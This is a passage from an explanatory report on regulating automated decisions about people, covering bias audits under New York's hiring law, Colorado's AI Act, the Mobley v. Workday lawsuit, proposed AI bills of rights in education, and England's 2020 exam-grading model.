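Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard this ratio as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 0.80 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). This is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio of 0.60 doesn't prove discrimination. The rule also ignores the number of applicants. If 3 of 10 people in one group and 5 of 10 in the other had succeeded, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 times.

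None of the 70 refused applicants in group A can calculate the ratio, because each sees only one score. Even if all 70 appealed, the reviewers might find every attendance figure correct and uphold every refusal. The gap might come from the weight on attendance, if people in group A more often have jobs that keep them out of class. Only someone with the results for all 200 applicants, and a record of who belongs to which group, can discover this.

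The university then has to decide which differences count as unfair, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that the purpose of the scholarship is to support people who will finish their degrees, and that the program produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would finish | 30 | 50 |
| Receive the scholarship | 30 | 50 |
| Receive it and would finish | 24 | 40 |
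| Receive it and would not finish | 6 | 10 |

In both groups, 80 per cent of the scholarships go to people who would finish, and 80 per cent of those who would finish get one. By these two measures the program is fair. But the impact ratio is 0.60, and among those who would not finish, 10 of 50 in group B get a scholarship, compared with 6 of 70 in group A. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if the groups differ in the share of people who would succeed and the predictions are imperfect, a program can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make both kinds of error at equal rates. Somebody has to choose between the measures and defend the choice, and it is better for the people who run the university to do this than for a programmer working alone.

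### Assessing the impact beforehand

An impact assessment makes an organisation consider such questions before it uses a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, ties the assessment to specific duties. A department answers roughly a hundred questions about the system, the decision and the people it affects, and the resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little effect that people can easily reverse, to Level IV, for those with very serious and irreversible effects.

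The duties increase with the level. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. From Level II upwards, the department must have outside experts review the system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve any Level IV system. The department must also publish the results of its assessment and test its data for unintended bias.

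The department fills in the questionnaire itself. Level III begins just above 50 per cent of the maximum score, and a department that reports enough protective measures gets a 15 per cent reduction, which would take a system from 55 per cent down to Level II. A student grant programme could then refuse people without a human decision because of the precautions its own officials reported. The directive is also government policy, not a statute. A department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board and its officials, and a refused applicant gains no new right to sue.

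Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

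Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a program to rank job applicants generally doesn't have to do one. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment either, so an organisation could report a serious risk and still use the system. The EU has postponed this duty, among others, to 2 December 2027. Until then, organisations in the EU mostly have to rely on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. They must do one before they use automated systems to evaluate people systematically and base significant decisions on the results, and they must consult the regulator if a high risk remains after their precautions.

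### New York's bias audits

A bias audit measures results, so it is harder to satisfy with good intentions alone. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require bias audits of commercial systems.

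The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses selection rates, as in the scholarship example. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose an employer scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and interviews those with at least 70 points, 30 from group A and 50 from group B. If 48 people in group A and 52 in group B score above the median, the auditor will report a ratio of 0.92, although the ratio for interviews is 0.60.

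Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies depends on how the employer uses the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

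This makes it very hard for outsiders to measure compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also not have used such a tool, have decided that theirs wasn't covered, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

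Employers also had a reason not to publish. The city's penalties come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. This may explain why the published ratios looked so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in the reports from the 2024 study were above 0.80. If employers with poor results tend not to publish, the published figures are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

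Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools in response to the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the software made their choices, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit those recruiters' decisions.

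### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is consistent with the figure of 96 per cent, because an audit usually contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent.

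Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Suppose 40 of the 100 applicants known to be in group A succeeded, as did 50 of the 100 in group B, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Another 20 applicants didn't state their group. If all 20 belong to group A and failed, group A's selection rate is 40 ÷ 120, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If they all belong to group A and succeeded, the rate is 60 ÷ 120, and the ratio rises to 1.

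The researchers did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing people were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. The true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate, but this cannot be confirmed from the published audits.

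Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets an auditor use test data if an employer has too few real results, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also combine data from many employers, so a company can rely on an audit with little or no data about its own applicants. This matters because employers set their own thresholds, and the same software can produce different ratios at different companies.

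Several of the researchers' recommendations would be cheap to carry out. Employers would submit each audit to the city in a standard format, and the city would keep all of them on one public page. An employer can now replace last year's audit with this year's at the same web address, and outsiders can compare the two only if one of them saved a copy. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool.

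### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had been "ineffective" in enforcing Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

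The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that ignored the law completely.

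The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and check audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI carries out many of these bias audits, the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said its resources were limited.

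That reply isn't convincing, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, wouldn't see widespread non-compliance if it existed. Job applicants are also badly placed to complain, because they rarely know that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it did, and the department cited its budget instead of its powers when it answered them.

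The city now has more means to enforce the law. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. His department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The city relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office says its annual report in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools.

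### Records and developers' documents

Auditors, regulators and courts need records, and a deployer that bought its system often doesn't have them. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's new Act will require developers to give deployers documents that describe the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its decisions. Developers must also report important updates, and must say so if they withhold information that deployers need for their notices to the public.

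In the scholarship case, this could prevent the error with applicants who join a school late. If the company that sold the program knows that the program reads 50 classes attended as 50 per cent, the company has to tell the university. But the duty covers only known limitations, and the Act doesn't require the developer to test the program to find others. The duty also applies only if the developer sold, configured or otherwise offered the system for consequential decisions. A university that writes its own program and doesn't share it doesn't count as a developer.

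The duty to keep records for three years has a similar gap. It covers only records that show compliance with the Act, and the Act doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups. The university could therefore keep every notice, version number and change log and still have no record that its impact ratio was 0.60.

### Who pays

In Colorado, existing discrimination law mainly determines whether an organisation owes damages, but the Act determines how developers and deployers share them. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 for discrimination and finds the developer 60 per cent at fault and the employer 40 per cent. The developer then owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The Act doesn't make each of them liable for the whole sum, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $40,000 unless other law allows more.

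A developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer chooses whom to hire using a program designed to schedule interviews, the developer can normally avoid liability by showing documents that state the program's purpose, which leaves the employer to pay any damages.

The Act also voids indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to pay the other's damages, if they protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts. Without this rule, a large developer might insist on such a clause in its standard terms, and a small employer might have to accept it. The employer would then owe the full $100,000, and the developer would have little financial reason to correct its software. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and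 Sisto, 2026) advises companies to review their contracts immediately because of this rule. Companies may still insure themselves, and a developer that has supplied the required documents may still rely on an indemnity for uses it didn't intend.

All of this helps only people who can prove discrimination. An applicant who never receives the required notice can't sue under the Act and has to rely on the attorney general. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a small sum for supervising every employer, lender, landlord and university in the state that relies on such software, even though the Act will be in force for only half of that year and the department can use its existing staff.

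Allowing private lawsuits creates a risk that lawyers will sue over trivial errors in notices and that companies will settle to avoid the expense. But a law that only one office can enforce depends heavily on that office's budget and priorities, as New York's experience shows.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test case on whether a company that makes hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

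Workday replied that it wasn't an employer, and the discrimination laws Mobley relied on mostly concern employers. The law firm Maynard Nexsen explains that the court let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would bring it within the legal definition of an employer. On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary permission for other applicants to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that she relied on the allegation of a uniform policy that affected all applicants, and declined to require stronger evidence at that stage.

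Mobley can bring the claims without proving that Workday meant to exclude anyone, because under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice may be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants this protection. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held the same, but neither covers California, and the judge let the claim continue. In June she also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

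Private cases of this kind now matter more. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking class actions on behalf of Black applicants and other protected groups, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse, and to dissolve the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the filings, Workday argues that employers make the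 decisions and that each chooses which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

That last argument may be correct, but applicants could hardly have collected the evidence themselves. Nobody told most of them whether the employer had switched the features on. The data the plaintiffs obtained also don't include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and nobody can use the data to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

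Workday also makes a weaker argument based on the plaintiffs' reports, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that didn't. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so their reports would look much the same whether or not the software discriminated. A proper test would compare success rates by age for all applicants, with and without the features.

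The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was the employers' agent. If the judge breaks up the groups, Mobley can still pursue his own claims, but few of the others could afford to sue alone.

### The duties Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2024 law would have required organisations to look for such patterns themselves. Under its terms, developers and deployers of high-risk AI had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination by their systems. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Organisations that met these duties were presumed to have taken reasonable care.

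The legislature repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it in 2024 with reservations, complaining that it created a complex compliance regime and regulated results regardless of intent. Companies considered "reasonable care" too vague a standard for a field in which experts disagree about what fairness means. They also argued that discrimination was already illegal, so the law mainly added paperwork that small firms could least afford.

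The federal government objected on other grounds. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that, as Marmor and colleagues report, singled out Colorado's law as "excessive State regulation". It also suggested that the law might force AI systems to give false results to avoid differences between groups. xAI sued the following April, and the Justice Department intervened that month.

The worry about false results has some basis. To raise the impact ratio in the scholarship example from 0.60 to 0.80 without taking scholarships from group B, the university would have to give 10 more to group A. Only 6 people in group A who don't yet have a scholarship would finish their degrees, so at least 4 of the new scholarships would go to people who wouldn't finish. But the repealed law didn't require equal results. It defined discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact, and required reasonable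 care to prevent it. A university that found the gap, checked whether attendance really predicts who finishes, and recorded its reasons would have had a good defence.

Supporters of the old duties, among them consumer and labour groups, argued that existing discrimination law isn't enough because it depends on victims who can prove their case. The organisation has the data, chose the system, and can find a problem before the system has refused thousands of people. Mobley's lawsuit illustrates the difficulty of proving a case, since after more than three years the parties are still arguing about whom the software scored. The new Act gives individuals better information after a refusal, but correcting one person's record doesn't fix a pattern of discrimination across many decisions.

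The new Act does reach further in one respect, the kinds of system it covers. Marmor and colleagues point out that the 2024 law covered only systems that draw inferences, whereas the new one also covers simple programs that calculate or check something. The old law would probably not have covered the scholarship formula or any American equivalent of Robodebt.

Both opponents and supporters of mandatory assessments can cite New York's experience. Opponents can say that employers published few audits, many of them poor, and that nobody knows whether hiring became fairer. Supporters can answer that New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them, never collected the audits, and hardly enforced the law. Colorado's 2024 law might have worked better because it would have let the attorney general demand the assessments, but it never took effect, so there is no evidence either way.

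The repeal seems to have gone too far. The annual assessments and management programmes may well have produced paperwork without doing much to protect people, but calculating selection rates by group takes little work for an organisation that already has the results in a database. The legislature could have kept the duty to calculate these rates and required organisations to explain large gaps to the attorney general on request. Even this narrower duty has a drawback, because the university would have to ask applicants for their race and sex, and some would understandably decline to answer.

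## What educators and student groups have proposed

Schools and universities can adopt their own rules without waiting for legislators. Since 2022, teachers, student advocates and public bodies have written several sets of rules for them. Many of the American authors call their text a bill of rights, but nobody can enforce such a text in court unless a legislature or an institution adopts it.

### The White House blueprint

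In October 2022 the Biden administration published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for automated systems in every sector. The first three would protect people from unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination and abusive data practices. Under the fourth, people should know that an organisation is using an automated system and understand how it affects the outcome. Under the fifth, they should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix problems. The full text treats education as a sensitive field, in which a human should consider any adverse or high-risk decision.

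The principles weren't binding. Mollenkamp (2022) reported in *What the White House 'AI Bill of Rights' Means for Education* that critics immediately called them "toothless". Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still welcomed the government's recognition that machine-learning tools were violating students' rights.

Congress never turned the Blueprint into law, and the White House removed it from its website after President Trump took office in January 2025. It is still available in the Biden White House archive, and its ideas remain in the texts that educators based on it.

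### What teachers want a say in

*A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education* (Conrad, 2023) quoted the five principles word for word, argued that they should become law, and added separate rights for educators and students. Conrad is an English professor at the University of Kansas. According to eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education*, the journal *Critical AI* published the article online seven months before the issue it was written for, to inform discussions already under way.

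Conrad proposes that educators have a say before their institution buys any automated system that affects teaching, and that subject experts be able to question the vendor. Conrad also proposes that educators help write the institution's AI policies, get training, and decide whether to use AI in their own courses, with no penalty for refusing.

The GDPR, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's Act don't give a deployer's staff a say in which system it buys, although that choice determines much of what happens later. In the scholarship example, a teacher who knew how often colleagues forget to mark the register could have warned the university against buying a program that gives attendance a weight of 0.2. Once the program is running, the teacher can only help one applicant at a time.

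The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes a case from Baltimore County, where a school's camera system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A teacher could have asked the vendor how often the system raised false alarms, even though they couldn't have predicted that particular error.

In 2025, the American Association of University Professors went further than Conrad by recommending that committees of faculty, staff and students, elected by their own groups, review AI purchases and policy. Teleki, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Due Process Deficit* that 71 per cent of about 500 members who answered the association's survey were concerned that administrators made AI policy without meaningful input from faculty and students. Members of a professors' association may worry about this more than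 other faculty do.

Amendola, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators*, wrote for primary and secondary school teachers. They belonged to a task force of the EngageAI Institute, and the US National Science Foundation supported their work. Their six rights are:

- support, including equipment, policies and training
- agency over whether, when and how to use AI
- fairness in how schools introduce it
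- equitable access to good tools
- advocacy, which includes resisting a tool
- information about who made a tool, its purpose, its data practices and the evidence that it works

Colorado will require developers to give deployers similar information, but the purchasing office may never pass it on. EngageAI proposes that teachers receive it.

Professional autonomy can also cause unfairness. If two teachers share a course and only one lets a program mark essays, students get different treatment because of their timetable. Conrad makes teachers' autonomy subject to students' rights, so a student in the class that uses the program could ask for a human marker. Amendola and colleagues list no rights for students, so their text doesn't settle whether a student could do this.

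In *Explainable AI in education*, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) add an ethical duty to this freedom. They argue that educators should be able to explain to learners, parents and colleagues why they use a particular tool. They wrote for the European Commission, but the views are their own. The duty is fair if the teacher chose the tool, but a teacher whose school imposed it can only repeat the school's reasons. The duty therefore works best alongside the say over purchases that Conrad proposes. Explaining why a tool is used also differs from explaining a decision, since an officer might give excellent reasons for using the scholarship program but be unable to explain a score of 66.4.

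### What students would get

The rights Conrad proposes for students mostly concern coursework. Students should know which AI tools they may use, and be able to ask about them without arousing suspicion. They should also know when an automated process assesses their work, always be able to choose a human assessor instead, and be able to appeal. These rights don't clearly cover scholarships, so a scholarship applicant would have to rely on the White House principles that Conrad builds on.

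In April, the legal advocacy group Student Defense (2026) published the Student AI Bill of Rights for American colleges, which covers much more than coursework. According to Student Defense's *AI is Rapidly Transforming Higher Education*, its 15-member advisory board includes two staff members of the American Council on Education, a former federal trade commissioner and a former education undersecretary. But only one board member is listed as a student, and another sits on the governance council of a national student association. Student Defense also consulted students and faculty during the six months of drafting.

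Article I gives students the right to know when, where and how AI systems evaluate them, track them or make decisions about their educational future. The eCampus News opinion piece *Students need more than AI access* adds that students should know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI agent, and whether the college or another company can keep their data.

Under Article II, automated systems shouldn't have the final say in high-stakes decisions, such as those on admission, academic standing or a student's financial stability, and students can appeal. Refusing a scholarship would count as such a decision. But Student Defense's summary refers to "AI systems" in Article I and "automated systems" in Article II, so a formula written by people might be covered by Article II but not Article I. A college could then have to let applicants appeal a decision made with a formula that it never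 had to tell them about.

Article III says that students keep ownership of their work and personal data, and that they don't consent to the commercialisation of what they produce by enrolling. Conrad would similarly let students opt out of assignments that expose their creative work to uncompensated use. Students generally own the copyright in their essays, but this gives them little control over how others use them. In 2009 an American appeals court held that the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, could archive high-school students' essays without infringing their copyright. Article III would add some protection beyond copyright if colleges wrote it into their contracts with vendors.

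Article IV promises an education free from bias perpetuated by automated systems. No college could literally guarantee this, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. A college could keep a more modest promise to test for particular gaps and explain them.

Under Article V, on the benefits of AI, colleges should prepare students to work with it and, according to the opinion piece, prevent a two-tier system in which only affluent students can pay for the best tools. Rules on automated decisions rarely include such a demand, which would require colleges to spend money on students as well as restrain themselves.

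Student Defense asked colleges, state agencies and student associations to adopt the bill, but there is no public sign that any college has done so. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Student AI Bill of Rights* recommends it as a place to start thinking about students' perspectives but does not adopt it. Student Defense has since published guidance on admissions that builds on the bill, and plans more on financial aid.

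### Rules written by high-school students

High-school students have drafted their own texts. In *Learners Light the Way*, Glazer (2025), a principal who contributed to EngageAI's bill, describes how the bill led students at Mountain View High School to create an "AI Bill of Rights for Students".

In July 2026 students from all 50 American states debated and passed a mock bill, Student Senate's *The STUDENTS FIRST Act* (2026). Education Week (2026) reported that staff at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute combined the students' own proposals into a first draft. MeriTalk SLG's *Students From All 50 States Draft National K-12 AI Framework* gives the vote as 82 to 16, but the title of the published copy gives it as 84 to 14.

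Under the bill, teachers couldn't rely solely on AI to grade students, find misconduct or make other decisions about a student's education. Students could appeal any punishment for misusing AI. High-school students could refuse to use AI tools and get another assignment, and administrators would have to consult students, staff and families before drafting rules.

The students' bill is strict on students, and would treat any use of AI without explicit permission as plagiarism. If a parent used AI to help with graded work without the teacher's permission, the school could suspend or expel the student, which punishes a child for a parent's actions. The bill's protection of teachers' professional judgement also conflicts with its call for consistent AI rules across all classes in the same course.

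### Guidance from public bodies

Australia's education ministers agreed on a framework for generative AI in schools in 2023, and schools began using it in 2024. It includes a contestability requirement, under which schools should inform the people a tool affects and give them opportunities to question its use, its outputs and any decision that drew on it. This is broader than a right to contest a decision, since a parent could object to the tool itself, but it is also weaker, because a school can let people ask questions without reconsidering anything. The framework has more official backing than any of the American texts, but it covers only generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to a school's use of a formula like the scholarship's.

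UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published guidance on generative AI in 2023. The agency asks governments to regulate the tools, protect data and set a minimum age of 13 for using them in classrooms. The guidance mainly covers how countries and institutions should introduce AI, with much less on how a student could challenge a decision.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) revise an edition from 2022. They are for primary and secondary school teachers, as the Commission's *New guidelines to help teachers lead Europe's digital education* (2026) explains, so university staff need other advice. Teachers had some influence on the text because the European federation of teachers' unions sat on the expert group, according to ETUCE's *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines*.

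The new edition explains the AI Act and the GDPR, but its authors finished the manuscript in November 2025, before the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Teachers should check any date it gives for those rules.

The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* covers education as one of eight public sectors. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The education chapter includes student assessment and vocational guidance, and is organised around privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability, and the duties of business. The handbook can help a ministry apply existing human rights to marking software, but it doesn't create new rights for students.

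### Four questions

Some institutions have written similar rules for themselves. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of United States University, a distance-learning institution, is an unusually detailed example. The table compares it with the proposals.

| | Must students be told? | Must a human decide? | Can students appeal? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Yes | A human should consider adverse or high-risk decisions | Yes, to a person who can remedy the problem | The notice should name who is responsible for the system |
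| Conrad | Yes, if a system assesses their work | Yes, on their work | Yes | Nobody named |
| EngageAI | No; information goes to educators | No rule | No rule | Shared among teachers, administrators, families and others |
| Student Defense | Yes | Yes, in high-stakes decisions | Yes | Nobody named in its summary |
| Student Senate | Yes, about data collection; families hear about AI use each year | AI can't be the sole basis | Yes, against punishment for misusing AI | Teachers, for tests they make with AI; otherwise unclear |
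| Australia | Yes | Teachers and school leaders keep control | They can question decisions | Teachers and school leaders |
| United States University | Yes | Yes | Yes | A named reviewer, and an owner for each system |

Most of the texts call for notice, human decisions and some form of appeal. They are much vaguer about who is responsible for errors, perhaps because a bill of rights lists people's rights and lets the institution decide who must uphold them. But an applicant whose attendance figure is wrong needs to know whether to write to the school, the financial aid office or the company that sold the program.

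United States University's policy would handle that case well. It bars AI from making the final decision on financial-aid eligibility. The person responsible must review the relevant source information, consider context the model lacks, and have the authority to override the model, so an officer should look at the register. Students must be able to correct inaccurate data and seek a human review or appeal, and the records must identify the AI's contribution and the reviewer.

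Naming one reviewer can make that person a scapegoat for a bad system, as Green warned about human oversight in general. The policy reduces this risk by also giving each system an owner, who is responsible for its approval, monitoring and retirement. The text of the policy isn't evidence of how the university follows it in practice.

### How common such rules are

Surveys show that AI policies have spread, but most govern students' use of AI rather than institutions' use of it on students. In 2023 UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10 per cent had policies or formal guidance on generative AI. In UNESCO's 2025 survey of its university networks, about a fifth of respondents said their institution had a formal policy, and another two fifths said it was developing guidance. The two surveys covered different groups, so they don't measure growth precisely.

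The best evidence on procedures comes from Teleki and colleagues, who audited 79 American universities in December 2025. Three paid annotators searched each university's official web pages for 11 items, such as a definition of AI use, a student committee on AI policy, and a rule that a human must review findings of misconduct. They gave one point for a clear statement and half a point for a partial one. The University of New Hampshire scored highest, with about 82 per cent of the possible points, and two universities tied for lowest with 27 per cent.

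Universities generally scored better on written rules and help for faculty than on committees, published revisions and safeguards for AI-detection tools. Strength in AI research made little difference. The California Institute of Technology came 71st, well below several small teaching colleges.

The ranking is less reliable than this pattern. Annotators often disagreed about the same item, and changing the weights of the four categories moved one university 46 places. The audit also missed rules on password-protected pages, which enrolled students may find easily but applicants can't.

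A more important limit for this report is that none of the audit's 11 items directly covers appeals, even though Teleki and colleagues conclude that most universities publish nothing about what recourse accused students have. The items don't cover admissions or financial aid either, so a university could get full marks while using an automated system to deny scholarships without telling anyone.

*Higher Education Policymakers Are Focused on Preparing Students for AI*, an article from the American education advocacy group EdTrust, similarly argues that policymakers have concentrated on preparing students for an AI economy and may be overlooking how to protect them from the AI that colleges use.

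### Weak enforcement and vague duties

The obvious criticism of these bills is that a college can ignore them. Amendola and colleagues reply that they use "right" in the moral sense of a justified claim on others, and that their text is a starting point. Their reply describes the text fairly, but it won't help a teacher whose school has already bought the software.

Adopting a bill of rights can give it some legal force. Teleki and colleagues point out that American universities, both private and public, are bound by their own published procedures, and courts can review whether they followed them. If a college adopted Article II of the Student AI Bill of Rights and then let a program refuse scholarships by itself, an applicant might have a legal claim. That legal risk may explain why colleges are more willing to praise such documents than to adopt them.

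Vague wording is a bigger problem when a rule has legal force. A college could claim that a program isn't the "final arbiter" because an officer signs the list of refusals, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough. United States University's duty to review source information is less open to dispute. Conrad criticised a set of principles from the Russell Group of British universities for being vague about "appropriate use", but the last right in each of Conrad's own lists is also vague. It forbids any system that impinges on a person's "legal rights" and counts the rights listed above it among them, although they aren't law.

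Some proposals deliberately leave details open. The *AI Ethical Guidelines* from EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, let each institution decide whether to build the principles into its policies or base its own framework on them. This flexibility makes sense for teaching methods, since a nursing school and an art college have different needs. It is harder to defend for rules on notice and appeal, because a refused applicant needs much the same protection at both.

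### The burden on teachers

Giving students new rights often adds to teachers' work. The students' mock bill would have teachers write an AI policy for every course, check all AI-generated material, investigate suspected misuse personally and take a training course every two years. Conrad's right to a human assessor could take more time. A teacher with 120 students who spends ten minutes marking each essay would need 20 hours to mark them all, and can't know in advance how many students will ask for a human assessor.

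Conrad and EngageAI anticipated part of this objection, and both demand institutional support for training. Conrad writes that educators can't be expected to add training to their existing workload. Neither says who should pay for it. The mock bill does ask for federal money, with a guaranteed minimum for each state.

The time human marking takes is also a weaker objection than it seems, because teachers did this work before the software arrived. A school that introduced automated marking to save 20 hours can keep some of that time if few students ask for a human marker. If it has already used the time to give each teacher more students, nobody will be free to do the human marking that students have a right to. A school should therefore decide how to staff human marking before it buys the software, while teachers can still object.

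## Admissions, marking and misconduct accusations

Schools and universities use automated decision systems to set grades, accuse students of cheating, monitor them and choose applicants. These systems often produce a judgement or prediction about a student, which no one can check against a register the way anyone could check the attendance figure in the scholarship case.

### England's 2020 grades

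In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including A levels, which decide many university places. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report by the exam regulator, describes how grades were awarded instead. Teachers stated the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. Exam boards then applied a statistical model to bring the grades into line with earlier years.

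Using teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Some schools were far more generous than others. According to Ofqual's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one private college gave an A* to 73.8 per cent of its chemistry students, although only 34.2 per cent had earned one in earlier years. Research suggested that teachers predict the exact grade slightly less than half the time but are much better at ranking students. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, except in small classes, ignored the teachers' grades.

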